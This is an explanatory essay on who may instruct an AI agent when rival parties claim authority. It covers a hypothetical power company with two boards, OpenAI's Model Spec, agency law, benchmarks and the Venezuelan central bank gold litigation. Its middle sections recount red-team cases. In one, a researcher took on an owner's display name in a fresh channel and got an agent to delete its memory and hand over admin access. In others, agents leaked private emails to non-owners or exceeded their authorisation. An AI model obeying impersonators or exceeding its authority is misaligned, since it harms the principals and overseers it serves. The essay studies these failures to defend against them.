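# Whose instructions count when rival claimants assert authority over an AI

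## What it means for authority over an AI to be disputed

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone instead of only answering questions. Authority over an agent is disputed when two or more parties each claim to hold the position from which it takes orders, or when the party giving the orders has seized that position from someone else. Courts have long faced the same problem when two governments each claim the right to instruct a bank that holds their country's money.

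*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a human principal, breaks the goal into smaller tasks, acts by calling tools or other software, observes the results and updates its plan, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check on such a system far less often than it acts, so its mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's. A reader can usually catch a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a financial account can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and can repeat it before anyone notices. Syed and colleagues are concerned with errors by the model, but the point holds equally for an agent that makes no technical error and obeys the wrong person.

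The principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions, such as which accounts it can use and who may give it orders. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. A firm that deploys an agent for its own business is both operator and principal.

When the principal is an organisation, its instructions have to come through directors, managers and the staff they authorise. Everyone may then agree on who the agent works for but still disagree on whose orders count.

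### The power company

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to run its payments and fuel purchases. After a disputed shareholder vote, two boards of directors give the agent instructions. Board A holds the administrator credentials, the passwords and keys for changing the agent's permissions. Board B says the vote removed Board A. The company's account holds $40 million, and a $3 million payroll is due on Friday. Board A orders the agent to move $25 million abroad, and Board B tells it not to.

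The company has enough cash for both the payroll and the transfer, with $12 million left over. It owes its staff their wages whichever board is right. The transfer is harder to decide because it depends on which board is legitimate. If A is still the rightful board, the $25 million transfer may be ordinary treasury business, and an agent that refuses to make it lets outsiders block the company merely by asserting a claim. If B is right, an agent that makes the transfer sends five-eighths of the company's cash abroad on the orders of people who had no right to give any.

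Doing nothing is also unsafe, because a power company that stops ordering fuel will eventually stop generating electricity. Syed and colleagues place critical infrastructure in the highest of their four risk tiers, where failure causes irreversible harm. They place managing financial accounts one tier lower, where harm is significant but recoverable. "Recoverable" seems optimistic for money sent abroad on a disputed order.

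Both boards accept that the agent works for the company. Each says that it alone speaks for the company.

### A published chain of command

A chain of command ranks the sources of instructions to determine which prevails when they conflict. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains one of the best-known examples. OpenAI announced the newest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version reorganises the guidance around five values, and the section on the first, faithfulness to human intent, contains an updated chain of command. In outline, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates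 Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

OpenAI's vocabulary needs some care. Its "developer" is a customer who builds an application on its models, and so an operator in the sense given above. OpenAI itself is the developer in that sense, since it trains the model. The version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had five levels of authority and a sixth category for material with none:

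| Level | Source of the instruction | Example at the power company |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, which no message can override | A rule against contributing to catastrophic risks |
| System | Rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or in messages it adds | A rule to operate within applicable law |
| Developer | Messages from the operator | The company's standing instructions on payments and fuel |
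| User | Messages from end users | A manager's request to order next week's fuel |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override | The tone and format of reports |
| No authority | Tool outputs, attachments, quoted text | An invoice or email that the agent reads |

Under the 2025 rules, the model first gathers every instruction that might apply and gives each the authority of its source. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that it suspects is a mistake. Material in the bottom row counts only as information unless a higher instruction delegates some authority to it.

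The application around the model labels each message with a role, and the model starts from that label rather than working out for itself who holds which rank. This fits OpenAI's aim, explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that models follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI wrote that if it instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same post describes the Spec as partly a target that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet.

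OpenAI can also change the ranks. Its *Model Release Notes* record that until September 2025 the top level, then called Platform, had the same authority as System. Such a change determines how much authority a rank has, but not who holds that rank inside a customer's company.

### Four situations that look alike

An agent that receives an order it perhaps should not follow may be in any of four situations, and the remedies differ.

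**Instructions from different ranks conflict.** The company's standing instructions require a second approval for payments to new suppliers, and a clerk tells the agent to skip it. The company, as operator, outranks the clerk, who is a user, so the agent should refuse. The ranking fully settles this case because it gives a right answer that everyone involved could look up.

Models do not always find that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 models sets of requests from several people at once. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model had to list which instructions it accepted and which it refused. Models lost points for accepting instructions they should have refused and for refusing ones they should have accepted.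 Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 97.3 out of 100, and Llama 3 8B lowest, with 14.8. Conflict also made models worse at carrying out requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, executed 94.2% of requests correctly when users' instructions agreed and 86.8% when they clashed.

These tests cover only ranking. Each simulated user has a job and a level of authority that the model can see, and no two users claim the same job. Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy as a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation. They argue that authority in real deployments should come from explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent. That advice is usually sound for most organisations, but it doesn't resolve the dispute at the power company. The shareholders own the company and delegate authority to a board by voting, and the two boards dispute that vote. A written policy that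 the agent obeys "the board" doesn't settle which board it should obey.

**An outsider impersonates a principal.** A fraudster emails the agent in the name of the finance director and asks for a payment to a new account. Authentication, which proves that a message comes from a given person or account, helps here. A fraudster who cannot log in as the director or sign a message with the director's key should fail to get the payment.

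The 2025 Spec provides a second safeguard. The contents of an email have no authority by default, and when the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user to confirm it before taking any action with serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to carry out new security procedures posted on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it calls for disabling two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should stop and ask the user whether these are really the instructions to follow. However, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that some agents accepted superficial identity cues as proof of an owner's authority. Asking the user is still a clear remedy in principle, and it works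 because there is a genuine user whose authority nobody disputes.

Boards A and B are rival claimants because each says it is the company's board. Neither is impersonating anyone, and the agent could verify the identity of every director on either board without learning which board has entitlement, the right to hold a position and give instructions in it.

The chain of command has one place for the operator, and two parties claim it. Between messages of equal rank, the 2025 rule is that the later one prevails. This is sensible when one person changes their mind and orders fuel from a different supplier, but between rival boards it favors whichever wrote last. Suppose A orders the transfer at 9:00, B cancels it at 10:00, A repeats the order at 11:00, and the agent sends the money at 11:05. B's next message can supersede A's instruction, but it cannot bring back the $25 million. The format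 of the messages can also hide the dispute altogether. Yang and colleagues point out that the interfaces they tested put several people's words into a single "user" role, with the names included as text. Two rival boards could then appear to the model as one user who keeps contradicting earlier requests, which is the case that the later-message rule fits.

Under the Spec, OpenAI also wants an agent that is unsure of a user's goals to err on the side of caution and keep irreversible costs low. A model that noticed the dispute would therefore have good reason to hold the $25 million for now. But this guidance does not establish which board could later authorize the money's release, and if the model asked for clarification, it would get two incompatible answers.

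**A usurper holds working credentials.** A usurper is a party who exercises authority that belongs to someone else. If the shareholders validly removed Board A, then A became a usurper at that moment, even though its passwords still work. Authentication does harm in this case because it makes A's orders seem reliable when they are not.

With the administrator credentials, Board A could also rewrite the company's standing instructions to tell the agent to treat everything from Board B as fraud. The application would label this instruction as the operator's because it came through the operator's channel, while Board B's protests would arrive as emails with no authority. An agent that strictly followed the chain of command would then rank the rightful board below the one the shareholders had dismissed.

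Now suppose instead that the vote was invalid. Board A is still the board, B is a group trying to take over the company, and the instruction to ignore B is prudent. The agent receives the same messages, with the same labels and valid logins, in both cases, so a rule that uses only the ranking and the credentials can't treat them differently.

The power company case involves both rival claims and a possible usurpation, but either can occur without the other. Two boards could each hold valid passwords, so access would give neither an advantage. Or B's members could be locked out and unable to reach the agent, which would then receive A's orders with no sign that anyone objected.

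Anyone higher in the chain who tried to settle the dispute, for instance by cancelling A's access, would first have to take a view on B's claim. OpenAI ranks above the operator in the Spec, but its top rank concerns the limits of the model's behaviour. That rank gives OpenAI no special knowledge of who won a shareholder vote at a customer's company.

Chen and colleagues break the control of delegated action into questions about which principal the agent represents, whether an action is within its permitted scope, and whether an instruction is valid for that principal. In the example, both boards would say that the agent represents the company, and payments are clearly within its scope because they are its job. The boards disagree only about whether an instruction is valid for the company. Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated method among the 58 studies that reliably keeps an invalid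 authorisation from leading to a consequential action.

### Why courts are worth consulting

The same problem arose with states long before computers existed. Like a company, a state can act only through people, and it continues to exist while rivals fight over who governs it. Its money stays in banks, and its wages and debts keep falling due. A bank holding that money is in much the same position as the agent at the power company. It has no claim to the money, it receives opposite orders from two parties who both say they are its customer, and it may be liable for the money if it obeys the wrong one. The English courts faced such a dispute when two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank each claimed the right to give instructions about gold held in London.

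Judges in such cases had to choose between claimants or explain why the choice was not theirs to make, whereas a benchmark can start from an assumed ranking. They gave reasons that later courts could test against new facts. Their criteria have been recognition by an outside authority, effective control, and legitimacy.

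## Proving who is speaking and proving who is entitled

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long treated identity and authority as separate matters. A warehouse clerk can prove who she is and still have no authority to sell the warehouse. The standard American statement of the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. English law is broadly similar.

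### How authority begins and ends

An agency relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The agent's actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do. Some of it is express, given in spoken or written instructions. The rest is implied and covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal also sets a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the agent can reasonably pick a $95 service over a $75 one that has had problems lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

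Apparent authority protects outsiders. A company must honour a deal that someone makes in its name if the outsider reasonably believes the person has authority and that belief comes from something the company itself said or did. The person's own assurances are not enough. Suppose the power company has let its treasurer sign fuel contracts for years, and the board then privately tells the treasurer to sign nothing above $1 million. A regular supplier who doesn't know about the limit agrees a $2 million contract with the treasurer. The treasurer had no actual authority to sign it, but the company must still pay, and can then pursue the treasurer for breaking the instruction. The supplier is protected because it had no easy way to discover the limit, which the company could have disclosed.

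Actual authority ends when the task is complete, when an agreed period runs out, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer want the work done. The principal can also revoke it, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice. Notice includes facts the agent knows or has reason to know, and facts in a proper notification that the agent received but never read.

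Apparent authority can last longer than actual authority, because it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority. American law does not strictly treat directors as the company's agents, but outsiders who deal with a removed board can often rely on similar protection. If the shareholders validly remove Board A on Monday, and on Tuesday A has the AI agent order $2 million of coal from a regular supplier who has not heard about the removal, the company will probably have to pay. A supplier whom Board B had already warned would be in a weaker position. A's order can therefore bind the company even though A had no right to give it, so the supplier's right to payment is not evidence that A was still the board.

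These rules assume that someone can speak for the principal. If Board B announces that it has revoked the treasurer's authority, the announcement is effective if B is the company's board and has no effect otherwise. Agency law determines what follows in each case, but the company's voting rules determine whether B is the board.

### Which rules fit software

The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Agency law therefore applies to an AI agent mostly by analogy, although it applies directly to the people and companies around it.

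Implied authority carries over well. Riedl and Desai compare it to the familiar computer science problem that nobody can write down every constraint on a system that acts in the real world. One of their examples is a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy groceries seems to imply a sensible price, but during a bird flu outbreak it is hard to say whether the user would prefer expensive eggs or none.

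Apparent authority fits AI too, because it depends on the company's conduct and the outsider's belief, and neither requires a human intermediary. Riedl and Desai mention an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The passenger could see that the airline had put the chatbot on its website, but not what instructions the airline had given it.

The rules that discipline human agents fit AI agents badly. A human agent consents to the role, and one who exceeds it may have to pay for the harm or, in serious cases, go to prison. Software faces neither penalty, so any deterrent has to act on the people who build and run it. Human agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the principal's interests first. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the platform behind the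 agent has a deal with that seller. Even perfect loyalty would not settle the power company's dispute, because the agent owes its loyalty to the company, and each board says that loyalty requires obeying it. Riedl and Desai would also have agents disclose their principal to the people they deal with, but an agent sent by either board could truthfully tell a bank that it acts for the power company.

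The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) is more doubtful about the comparison. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) summarises Kolt's argument that AI agents know things their principals do not, have wide discretion, and lack the mechanisms that keep human agents loyal, and that conventional governance struggles with decisions that are fast and hard to interpret. Kolt proposes identifiers for agents, real-time surveillance and logs. At the power company, these would be valuable in a later lawsuit because they would show exactly what Board A ordered and when, but they would not show whether A was still the board at the time.

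Notice may be the most useful idea to borrow. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an email that an agent reads has no authority but still counts as information, and notice requires only information. A supplier that reads Board B's letter does not have to obey B, but it can no longer claim it had no reason to doubt A. An AI agent could treat B's emails the same way. If it follows A's instruction to discard everything from B as fraud, it also loses the warning that A may lack authority.

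However, notice of a claim does not prove the claim. If one email from a self-described board were enough to stop payments, anyone could freeze the company. The legal test is whether it is still reasonable to believe that the old authority continues, so a certified count of the shareholders' votes should weigh far more than a bare assertion. It is also unclear whether a warning received only by the software gives the company notice. Courts usually attribute an agent's knowledge to the principal, but that rule was made for human agents.

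### Twenty researchers and six agents

Shapira and colleagues studied how AI agents respond to claims of authority in a live setting. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents, and many tried to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. The agents had email, the chat service Discord, and a shell that let them run commands and change files, including those that held their own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

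Every agent had an owner, whom Shapira and colleagues define as the person who first configures the agent, holds administrative control and can change its permissions. Nobody in the laboratory disputed who owned each agent. At the power company, the same definition would nearly make Board A the owner, because it has the passwords.

The study shows that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and the researchers could keep trying until something worked. Several failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

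Natalie Shapira asked two agents she did not own, Mira and Doug, to list, create and transfer files and to run other commands. They did most of what she asked, including tasks that served no purpose for their owner. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about lost emails, accused it of breaching privacy, and said that time was running out. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. When a stranger asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused but revealed the owner's private email address.

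Mira and Doug were misled without anyone faking an identity. They needed to check whether Shapira was entitled to what she asked for, and better authentication would not have done that. Shapira and colleagues observe that the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Two boards competing for an agent's obedience would each have strong reason to sound urgent, speak last and use coercion.

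Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent ID. A researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the ID did not match and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. It followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

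Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would probably have stopped this attack, which worked because authentication failed. It would not stop Board A after its removal, because Board A would log in under its own ID.

A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They messaged the Discord account to ask whether it was really Andy and were told yes, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account. When the researcher offered photographs or answers to personal questions as proof, Doug replied that accepting them would let the researcher define what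 counts as proof.

*Agents of Chaos* calls the agents' confidence unjustified. Shapira (2026), on the companion website of the same name, counts the case as a success because the outcome was correct. The paper's view matters more for the power company. In its email, Board B would make nearly the same request of the company's agent, to stop trusting whoever now uses the official account. If the agent checked by asking that account, Board A would reply that all was well. Doug's reply is sensible against a fraudster, but it also leaves a genuine owner who has lost access with no way to regain it.

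One researcher gained lasting influence over Ash without posing as its owner. He persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the Discord server, kept in an online document that he could edit. He later added a list of banned members, which Ash used to remove people from the server. Because Ash had agreed to follow the rules in the document, anyone who could edit it could change what Ash would do. Board A's ability to rewrite the agent's standing instructions would give it the same kind of power.

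### What the benchmarks measure

Unlike the laboratory study, benchmarks can estimate rates. In their review of assistants that involve several people, Chen and colleagues catalogued 118 risks, 21 of which concerned authority and control over resources.

Yang and colleagues tested how well models control access to information, as well as how they rank instructions. In a typical case, the model may show salary data to a human resources director but not to an engineer. Some simulated users falsely claimed authorisation or used role-play to get past the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting restricted information but only 60.4 for helping the people entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both, scoring 98.1 and 92.9. Protection also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a claimant who keeps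 asking may be more likely to get restricted information.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses software outside the model to decide which requests to grant. The software looks up each user's rank and permissions before the model runs, has the model answer each user separately, and blocks any reply that contains information its recipient may not see. With four models on the same benchmark, it preserved privacy under every access-control attack and raised accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points.

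Their formal rule for conflicts shows what happens when the ranking itself is in dispute. Each user *k* has an authority level α<sub>k</sub> and a set of non-negotiable goals G<sub>k</sub>. The software collects the goals of everyone at the highest level present:

G\* = the union of G<sub>k</sub> over all users *k* with α<sub>k</sub> = max α

An action is permissible only if it satisfies every goal in G\*. With a chief executive and an engineer, G\* contains only the chief executive's goals. If the power company enters both boards at the top level, G\* contains both "send the $25 million" and "do not send it". No action can satisfy both, so the rule, taken literally, forbids everything, including Friday's payroll. If the company enters only Board A at the top level, the contradiction disappears, but only because someone has already decided against Board B.

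*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any benchmark to separating authentication from entitlement. It consists of 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but one fact about authority differs, so the model should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

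In 45 of the pairs, a document by a verified colleague asks for an action, and only the list of permitted actions changes. The author's identity is equally certain in both halves and so cannot help. In another 45, a verified user makes the request directly, with or without permission. The remaining 45 turn on whether the runtime, the software that runs the agent, has verified the document's author. Across all three groups, ten models produced these results, as percentages of pairs:

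| Information given to the model | Both halves right | Did both actions | Did neither | Did only the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about authority | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| Who wrote each document, and whether verified | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| What actions are permitted | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

Verified authorship made no significant difference in the two groups where the answer depended on permission. The list of permitted actions did, raising the pass rate from 6.2% to 50.2% in the group with a verified colleague's document. Siu and colleagues calculated that software able to block every forbidden action would raise the overall pass rate to about 63%. Blocking cannot fix the remaining failures, in which the models did not complete permitted actions. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

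Siu and colleagues also examined four runtimes from the OpenClaw family, including OpenClaw. None passed the model a stable user ID or a list of what the user may do. Supplying both would be a clear improvement, but the benchmark assumes that an attacker cannot change the list of permissions. Board A can change it, so a model with a perfect score would enforce whatever permissions A had written.

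Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied the simpler case of one principal whose position nobody disputes. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and left the forbidden actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to delete it. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the principal before finishing and 21.6% when they did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often in some tasks than in others. Any benefit also depends on asking the right person. If an agent asked Board A whether A could send the money, A would probably say yes whether or not it had the authority.

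### Signed delegation

A signed delegation credential is a grant of authority that software can check. The issuer keeps a private key secret and makes the matching public key available to anyone. The issuer writes a statement of who may do what, within what limits and until when, and uses the private key to compute a signature for it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement, and the check fails if even one digit of a payment limit has been changed.

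The holder can pass on part of the authority in the same way. At the power company, the company's master key might sign a credential for the board, the board might let the treasurer approve payments of up to $5 million, and the treasurer might let the AI agent pay wages and fuel bills of up to $3 million. Before accepting a payment order from the agent, a bank would check four things:

1. Each signature matches its statement and comes from the key named in the credential above it.
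2. No credential grants more than the one above it.
3. The payment is within the limits of the last credential.
4. Every credential is still in date, and none appears on the list of those revoked.

Chen and colleagues point to related systems such as macaroons, a 2014 design that lets a holder add restrictions to a credential before passing it on but not remove any. Credentials like these could have prevented several of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. The person impersonating Chris had a display name but no key, and the researchers who asked for other people's emails had no grant authorizing access to them.

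Suppose the shareholders remove Board A on Monday evening, but A's credential stays the same. On Tuesday, A signs an order to send $25 million abroad, within the limit the company set for its board, and all four checks succeed. The checks show that someone with the board's key signed the order and that the company once authorized that key to sign such orders. But the right to sit on the board depends on the shareholders' vote, which the credential doesn't record.

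A valid signature rules out an outside forger, but nobody at the company was worried about one. As with A's passwords, the signature is equally likely to be valid whether or not the vote removed A, so it should not change anyone's estimate of which board is rightful. If the agent put the chance that A was the rightful board at 60% before checking the signature, it should still put it at 60% afterwards.

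Strong credentials can even make Board B's position worse. The stronger the credential, the more reasonable it is for a bank that has not heard about the vote to trust an order that passes every check, and the company may then have to bear the loss. Written powers of attorney have long had the same weakness. A dismissed agent who keeps the document can go on showing it to strangers, so a careful principal asks for it back and warns the people likely to see it.

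Revoking a credential is the digital equivalent of getting the document back, but someone has to have the power to revoke. If revoking requires the master key and Board A controls that key, A can leave its own credential in force and cancel any that Board B obtains. If B has the power instead, a group that lost the vote could cancel the rightful board's credential. Requiring both boards to sign would let either one block a revocation.

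Short expiry dates help more. If the board's credential lapsed every day unless someone renewed it, a removed board could misuse it for a day at most. But if A renewed its own credential, the expiry date would achieve nothing, and if nobody renewed it, the company would soon be unable to buy fuel. The renewal would have to come from someone outside both boards, such as a court or an official who keeps the register of company directors. The agent could verify the signature instantly, but it would be only as reliable as the signer's judgement about who won the vote.

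## Recognition by an outside authority

Recognition is a statement by an authority outside the dispute that it treats a given claimant as the holder of a position. English courts have long relied on the British government's recognition to settle who speaks for a foreign state. Under the one voice principle, they accept the government's statement of whom it recognises as conclusive.

Recognising a government is different from recognising a state. In the cases below, the dispute was over who could act for Russia or Venezuela, not whether those states existed. The Foreign Office's *Case on Behalf of the Foreign Secretary* (2021) explains that recognising someone as head of state signals a willingness to deal with that person as the country's representative.

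A judge who needs to know whom the government recognises writes to the Foreign Secretary, and the reply is called an executive certificate. It needs no special form, and a letter or a statement in court by the government's lawyer is enough. The judge may interpret an unclear certificate or ask for another. If the certificate is clear, neither side may bring evidence to contradict it.

### How the certificate became conclusive

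The principle took more than a century to become settled, as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board* (2021). In 1873 a judge did his own research into whether the ruler of Egypt was a sovereign, and consulted the Foreign Office as an afterthought. In 1894 the Court of Appeal said that he should not have done his own research, because the Crown's answer was decisive.

In *Luther v Sagor* (1921), a certificate from the British Foreign Office changed the outcome of a case. The Soviet government had seized a private company's plywood in Russia and sold it to a buyer who brought it to England, where the company sued to get it back. The company won at trial because the Foreign Office's letters were worded too cautiously for the judge to conclude that Britain had recognised the Soviet government. Before the appeal, the Foreign Office certified that Britain now recognised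 the Soviets as the de facto government, meaning the one actually in power whether or not it ought to be. The company then lost.

In *Duff Development v Kelantan* (1924), a company had won an arbitration award against Kelantan, a state on the Malay Peninsula. Kelantan claimed immunity as a sovereign state. The Colonial Secretary certified that it was independent, but enclosed documents that suggested otherwise. The Sultan had promised to deal with foreign powers only through Britain, and to follow a British adviser in everything except religion and Malay custom. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the certificate anyway. Lord Carson said he would have had great difficulty reaching the same conclusion from the documents.

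Lord Atkin gave the classic wording in *The Arantzazu Mendi* (1939): "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter." The case concerned a Spanish ship during the civil war. The Republican government sued for possession in London, and Franco's Nationalists claimed immunity as a sovereign government. Britain recognised the Republic as the only de jure government, the one entitled to rule, but told the court that the Nationalists had de facto administrative control of most of Spain. The Lords held that this control was enough for immunity, so the Republic could not pursue its claim.

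The judges in *Duff* agreed on the rule but gave different reasons for it. Lord Dunedin relied on comity, the courtesy that sovereigns owe one another. If the King treats a ruler as a fellow sovereign, the King's judges should not refuse that ruler the same respect. Lord Sumner thought the minister's letter was the best evidence of a fact, so a court could turn to the next best evidence if the Crown declined to answer. Viscount Finlay said the letter was not evidence, because it was the Crown's own statement on a matter "peculiarly within his cognizance".

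In 2021 the Supreme Court preferred Finlay's explanation of the certificate, which is that a court is asking whom the British government has recognised. The government can hardly be wrong about that, because recognition is its own act. A judge therefore cannot learn from the certificate who won an election abroad. On Sumner's view the court is asking about the foreign country itself, and a minister could be mistaken about that.

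### Two boards of one central bank

Nicolás Maduro had been Venezuela's president since 2013 and claimed to have won a second term in May 2018. Britain considered the election deeply flawed. On January 15, 2019, the opposition-led National Assembly declared that Maduro had usurped the presidency and that the constitution made the Assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, interim president. Britain and several European Union countries gave Maduro eight days to call fresh elections, but he did not. On February 4, the Foreign Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that Britain "now recognises Juan Guaidó as the constitutional interim President of Venezuela".

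Each president had a board for the central bank. Maduro had appointed its head in June 2018, and Guaidó appointed a separate board in July 2019 to manage the bank's reserves abroad. A week later Venezuela's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared that appointment void. Both boards claimed the right to give orders about some $1.95 billion of gold at the Bank of England and about $120 million that Deutsche Bank owed under a gold contract. According to the Court of Appeal's *Maduro Board v Guaidó Board* (2020), the Guaidó Board claimed no right to control the bank's assets inside Venezuela.

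In February 2020 Mr Justice Knowles asked the Foreign Secretary whom Britain recognised as Venezuela's head of state and as its head of government. An official quoted Hunt's announcement in reply and confirmed that it was still the government's position. But Britain kept an ambassador in Caracas accredited to Maduro, continued to receive Maduro's ambassador in London, and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative.

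Mr Justice Teare, who tried the case, ruled for the Guaidó Board in July 2020. He said that the announcement was clear and that Venezuela could not have two presidents, so Britain no longer recognised Maduro. Under the one voice principle, he could not look to the embassies for signs of a different view.

In October 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Males followed *Luther v Sagor* in using "de jure president" for the person who ought to hold power and "de facto president" for the person who actually holds it, so a country can have both at once. Hunt had plainly recognised Guaidó as the person entitled to be president. But he had not said that Britain refused to recognise Maduro in any capacity, and by calling for an end to the Maduro regime's "oppression" he had acknowledged that it still had substantial control. Males also pointed to the ambassadors. Britain might therefore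 be implicitly recognising Maduro as de facto president, and the court wanted the Foreign Office to say whether it was.

The answer could have decided the case, because the Maduro Board argued that courts should give effect to the acts of the ruler whom Britain recognised as actually in power, even when those acts conflicted with the rightful ruler's. The Board relied on judgments from the 1930s, when Italy occupied Ethiopia and civil war divided Spain.

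The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Court of Appeal's reading in December 2021, although that reading is hard to fault as a description of what Britain was doing. In the only full judgment, Lord Lloyd-Jones reasoned that Knowles had asked about an office with two claimants and the government had named one of them, which necessarily excluded the other. He held that the Court of Appeal should not have looked at the embassies, because a certificate would settle little if a party could reopen it by pointing to the government's conduct. Judges also could not infer recognition from that conduct, because they would be guessing at intentions that only the executive could form. In the 1930s cases, Britain had expressly recognised one ruler de jure and another de facto. Lloyd-Jones noted that Britain no longer used those terms, and doubted that the distinction was still useful in English courts.

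By then the Foreign Secretary had joined the case and told the court that since February 4, 2019 Britain had not recognised Maduro as head of state, "whether de facto or de jure". That answered the Court of Appeal's question, but Lloyd-Jones said the original certificate had been clear enough on its own.

### From the president to the board

Britain had recognised Guaidó as president but had not recognised the board he appointed. The Supreme Court applied the foreign act of state doctrine to the appointments. Under that doctrine, English courts do not question the validity of a foreign government's official acts within its own territory. Guaidó had signed the appointments in Caracas, and because the court had to treat him as president, it also had to treat the appointments as acts of the Venezuelan state.

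However, this doctrine does not cover the judgments of foreign courts, and the Supreme Court accepted that the Venezuelan tribunal's rulings against Guaidó's appointments might still count in England. It sent that question back to the Commercial Court but held that English judges could not give effect to a Venezuelan ruling if its reasoning depended on Guaidó not being president.

In 2022 Mrs Justice Cockerill refused to recognise the rulings, for three reasons set out in *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*, by the law firm Linklaters. The rulings were not the kind of judgment that binds everyone rather than just the parties. They started from the premise that Guaidó was not president. The proceedings had breached natural justice, the basic requirements of a fair hearing.

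On June 30, 2023, the Court of Appeal upheld the result on the second ground alone. According to *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023), the Maduro Board argued that rejecting Guaidó's presidency had to be a necessary part of the Venezuelan reasoning, but the court held that an unstated assumption was enough. The Board also argued that the tribunal had given other reasons that could stand by themselves, but the court accepted Cockerill's finding that nobody could separate them from the assumption about the presidency.

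This result is severe because the Court of Appeal's reasoning would exclude even an honest court's ruling if that ruling treated a different person as president. The Guaidó Board had alleged that the Venezuelan judges were corrupt and loyal to Maduro, which, if true, was a good reason to ignore them. But the Court of Appeal expressed no view on whether their proceedings were fair.

### After the interim government

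Guaidó had lost his position by the time of that ruling. In December 2022 the National Assembly voted to abolish the interim presidency, effective January 5, 2023, but kept the Guaidó Board in place. Britain said it respected the vote and told the court its 2020 letter no longer reflected its position. The Maduro Board argued that without a current certificate, the judges should investigate for themselves who was president.

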